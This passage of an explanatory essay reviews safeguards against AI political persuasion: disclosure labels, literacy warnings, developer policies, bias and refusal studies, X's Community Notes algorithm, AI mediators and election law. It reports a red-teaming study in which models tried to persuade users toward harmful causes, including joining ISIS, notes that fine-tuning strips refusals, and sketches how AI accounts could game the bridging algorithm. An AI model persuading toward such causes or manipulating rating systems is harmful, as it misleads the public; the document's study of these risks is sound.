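| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot, so the plain label gave them almost no new information. Those who learned the chatbot's purpose argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

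A general warning may do nearly as much. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants before a conversation that developers and users can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may then present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced attitude change by about 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%). Also telling participants which side the chatbot would take made no clear difference. Trust in AI in general did not fall measurably, which suggests the warning made people wary of political persuasion without putting them off chatbots altogether. The researchers did not test whether the warning would also make chatbots less effective at correcting false beliefs.

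The general warning has a practical advantage, because a school or a web browser can provide it without the persuader's help. A statement of purpose protects people only if the chatbot's operator is honest, and a covert influence operation would leave it out. Both kinds of warning may also lose their effect once people see them as often as cookie notices, but neither experiment lasted long enough to test this.

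Warnings do less to protect people from a chatbot that agrees with them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people told that a chatbot was sycophantic considered it slightly less objective and trusted it slightly less. But they felt just as well understood, and the warning had little effect on how far they followed its advice. So disclosure mainly weakens the first premise, and mainly for outward persuasion. It protects less against entrenchment, because someone who asks a partisan chatbot for encouragement already knows its purpose.

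Disclosure can also put honest persuaders at a disadvantage. In *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people, readers retained 17% less from a public health message when a notice said that AI had helped to create it. Hiding the use of AI damaged the source's reputation more if readers found out later, but that risk doesn't deter a troll with no reputation. The Debrief describes an experiment in which an AI label made false science posts seem more credible and correct ones less credible. A faction in government could exploit these effects by requiring strong warnings on its opponents' chatbots and exempting official ones.

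### What developers allow their models to do

Developers can forbid political uses of their models. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic had a similar ban until September 2025, when it narrowed the rule to deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters. A company can enforce such rules only on customers it can observe, and a campaign can avoid being observed by running an open model on its own computers.

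Developers can also train models to treat both sides alike. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair asking for the same kind of help from opposite political positions. Claude then judged whether both requests received equally thorough and willing answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Because Anthropic designed the test and used its own model as the judge, small differences in score mean little. The test also covers only requests that take a side, so it is weak evidence of how slanted a model's answers to neutral questions are.

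Even-handedness weakens the fourth premise, about unequal power, because it limits what an owner can do with a popular assistant. But someone has to decide what counts as even-handed. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and the order singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to exclude. A later president could keep the neutrality requirement and name a different ideology. If enough government contracts were at stake, a company might adjust the model it sells to everyone.

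Refusal is a simpler safeguard, and researchers can test it without trying to radicalise real people. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) told models to persuade a simulated user on 600 topics, from whether cake is better than pie to whether one should kidnap people for ransom. Another model checked whether each reply was an attempt to persuade. Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for joining the terrorist group ISIS. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still tried to persuade the user in about 30% of cases on the most ethically fraught topics.

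After the researchers told Google about the results, a newer version of Gemini 2.5 attempted persuasion on extreme topics more than 50 percentage points less often. Developers can therefore improve refusals quickly, perhaps with each new model. But refusals are easy to remove. GPT-4o refused 10% to 40% of the plainly harmful topics, and almost none after further training on harmful examples. Refusals also mainly protect people from persuasion that promotes crime and terrorism. Arguing for lower taxes or against a rival party is legitimate, and a model that refused to do it would be little use to a student preparing for a debate.

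Large developers also publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the precautions they will take. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, included persuasion. The revised version of April 2025 dropped it, and OpenAI said it would address the risk through its usage policies, its rules for model behaviour and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Slow entrenchment might never reach such a threshold, because each conversation can be harmless by itself.

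### How Community Notes rewards agreement across factions

On X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. At first X showed a note if at least 84% of raters found it helpful, which allowed a large faction to get its own notes published. In February 2022 X replaced this rule with a bridging algorithm, which favours notes that people with opposing views both find helpful. It fits all the ratings to a formula:

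predicted rating = baseline + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position).

The algorithm works out the positions from past ratings, not from users' stated politics. If a note's ratings depend on which side the raters are on, the last term accounts for them, and the note gets a low helpfulness score. X shows a note if that score is at least 0.40.

In this invented example, 90 raters lean left (position −1) and 10 lean right (position +1). A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. The baseline is 0.3. The real system also pulls all its estimates towards zero, which the example leaves out.

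| Note | Left: helpful | Right: helpful | All raters | Note's helpfulness | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the left likes it | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.2 | Shown | Hidden |
| Most on both sides like it | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.5 | Hidden | Shown |
| The same note, if the right votes it down together | 80% | 0% | 72% | 0.1 | Hidden | Hidden |

In the last row, a faction can no longer publish whatever it likes, but ten organised people out of a hundred can block a note that most people on both sides would have approved. A persuader with many AI accounts could also give some a left-wing rating history and others a right-wing one, then have both groups rate a note the same way.

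Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the ratings before and after the change. Contributors divided less cleanly into two camps afterwards, even though the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Independent evaluators found the later notes somewhat more helpful, but the difference could be due to chance. X changed in other ways over the same period, so the new algorithm may not be the only cause. Still, the result suggests that people judge in a less partisan way when a system rewards agreement with the other side.

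However, the notes are slow, and most never appear. Bertani and colleagues report that only about 13% of posts that receive a proposed note ever display one, on average 26 hours after the post. Half of a post's reposts on X typically come within about six hours. If the number still to come keeps halving every six hours, about 95% of reposts have happened by 26 hours.

Estimates of how much a note reduces a post's spread and engagement vary widely. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimates that notes cut later growth in reposts by 55% for right-leaning posts and 42% for left-leaning ones. But *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) mentions a research team that first found a 61% reduction in spread and later found no effect on engagement. If a note halves later reposts but arrives after 26 hours, it prevents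 only 2% or 3% of the total, although a quick note can prevent far more.

Since July 2025, X has let AI programs write Community Notes too, but people still rate them. AI can therefore produce corrections as fast as false claims, but the number of raters limits how many of those corrections readers see. The system also cannot correct omissions, as *Community Notes* (2025) points out, so a one-sided selection of true facts goes uncorrected.

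Community Notes mainly weakens the third premise, by providing a source that both factions have some reason to trust. Faster notes could also weaken the fifth, if they helped people agree about a new danger. But consensus is hardest to reach on the most divisive posts, so notes would help least with a danger that has already become partisan.

### AI mediators and AI correctors

A mediator tries to find a position that a whole group can accept, rather than adding context to a single post as a note does. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups of British participants wrote down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how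 each member would rank them. The system chose the draft with the best predicted support, the members criticised it, and the first model revised it.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Groups were less divided after the process, and the revised statements took account of minority objections. A virtual citizens' assembly that resembled the British population produced similar results.

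Mediation could weaken the third and fifth premises, since it can show people what they already agree on, and one system can serve thousands of groups. But the Habermas Machine does not check facts, so a group can agree on something false. Whoever controls the mediator also chooses which drafts people see. If two drafts are equally acceptable to a group and the operator always shows the one closer to its own policy, thousands of groups will move toward that policy, each believing it reached the position by itself. The participants had also volunteered to deliberate, and committed members of a faction may refuse to.

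AI can also correct false beliefs directly, as chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories do. In the pessimistic scenario in Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion*, technology companies under public pressure use automated systems to reply to misleading posts, and they improve the replies by measuring how well these change people's minds. Experts and authorities decide which beliefs count as correct. The companies thus build a tool for persuading people of official views, though everyone involved may think of it as fighting disinformation. As a real example of authorities misjudging what is correct, Barnes cites platforms' removal of posts suggesting that COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

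*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) suggests that such a system does not teach people to judge claims for themselves, which makes it more worrying. People who depend on an AI for each correction also depend on whoever decides what it should correct. The bridging rule offers partial protection because it requires approval from people who usually disagree, whereas an official corrector needs only its operator's approval.

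### What the law requires

European law regulates political advertising more strictly than it regulates chatbots. Regulation 2024/900, most of which has applied since October 2025, requires political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. If a sponsor uses personal data to choose the audience, recipients must also be told how. In response, Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the European Union. This weakens the second premise, about reach, because campaigns can no longer buy an audience from either company there. But it may strengthen the fourth, since parties and platform owners who already have millions of followers can still reach them for free.

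Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to substantially distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban would be hard to use against a chatbot that selects true facts, because a regulator would have to show both deception and significant harm. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has also required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, a plain label had no effect. They suggest extending the approach of the advertising rules to chatbots, so that people are also told what a chatbot is trying to make them believe. They want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

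The United States has no comparable federal law. Congress considered two labelling bills in 2023, the AI Labeling Act and the AI Disclosure Act, but passed neither, as Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* notes. By the end of 2025, 28 states had passed laws on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) in elections. Most of these laws require a disclaimer, often only in the weeks before a vote, and a few ban certain fakes. These laws do not address chatbots that argue in text. Even the rules for advertisements were only partly effective in 2026, when about a quarter of the AI advertisements counted by October carried a notice.

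Some of these laws have also failed in court. In July 2024 Elon Musk shared a parody advertisement with a fake voice of Kamala Harris, the Democratic presidential candidate. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, said that such videos should be illegal, and in September he signed new laws against election deepfakes. The video's creator sued, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down one of the laws for violating free speech and another for conflicting with a federal law that protects platforms.

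A law requiring disclosure of a chatbot's purpose would probably have a better chance of surviving in American courts than a ban on content. In a 2010 case, the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate election spending but upheld disclosure rules for political advertisements by eight votes to one. Foreign operations would ignore a disclosure law, but the campaigns that openly texted voters in 2026 would have found it hard to avoid.
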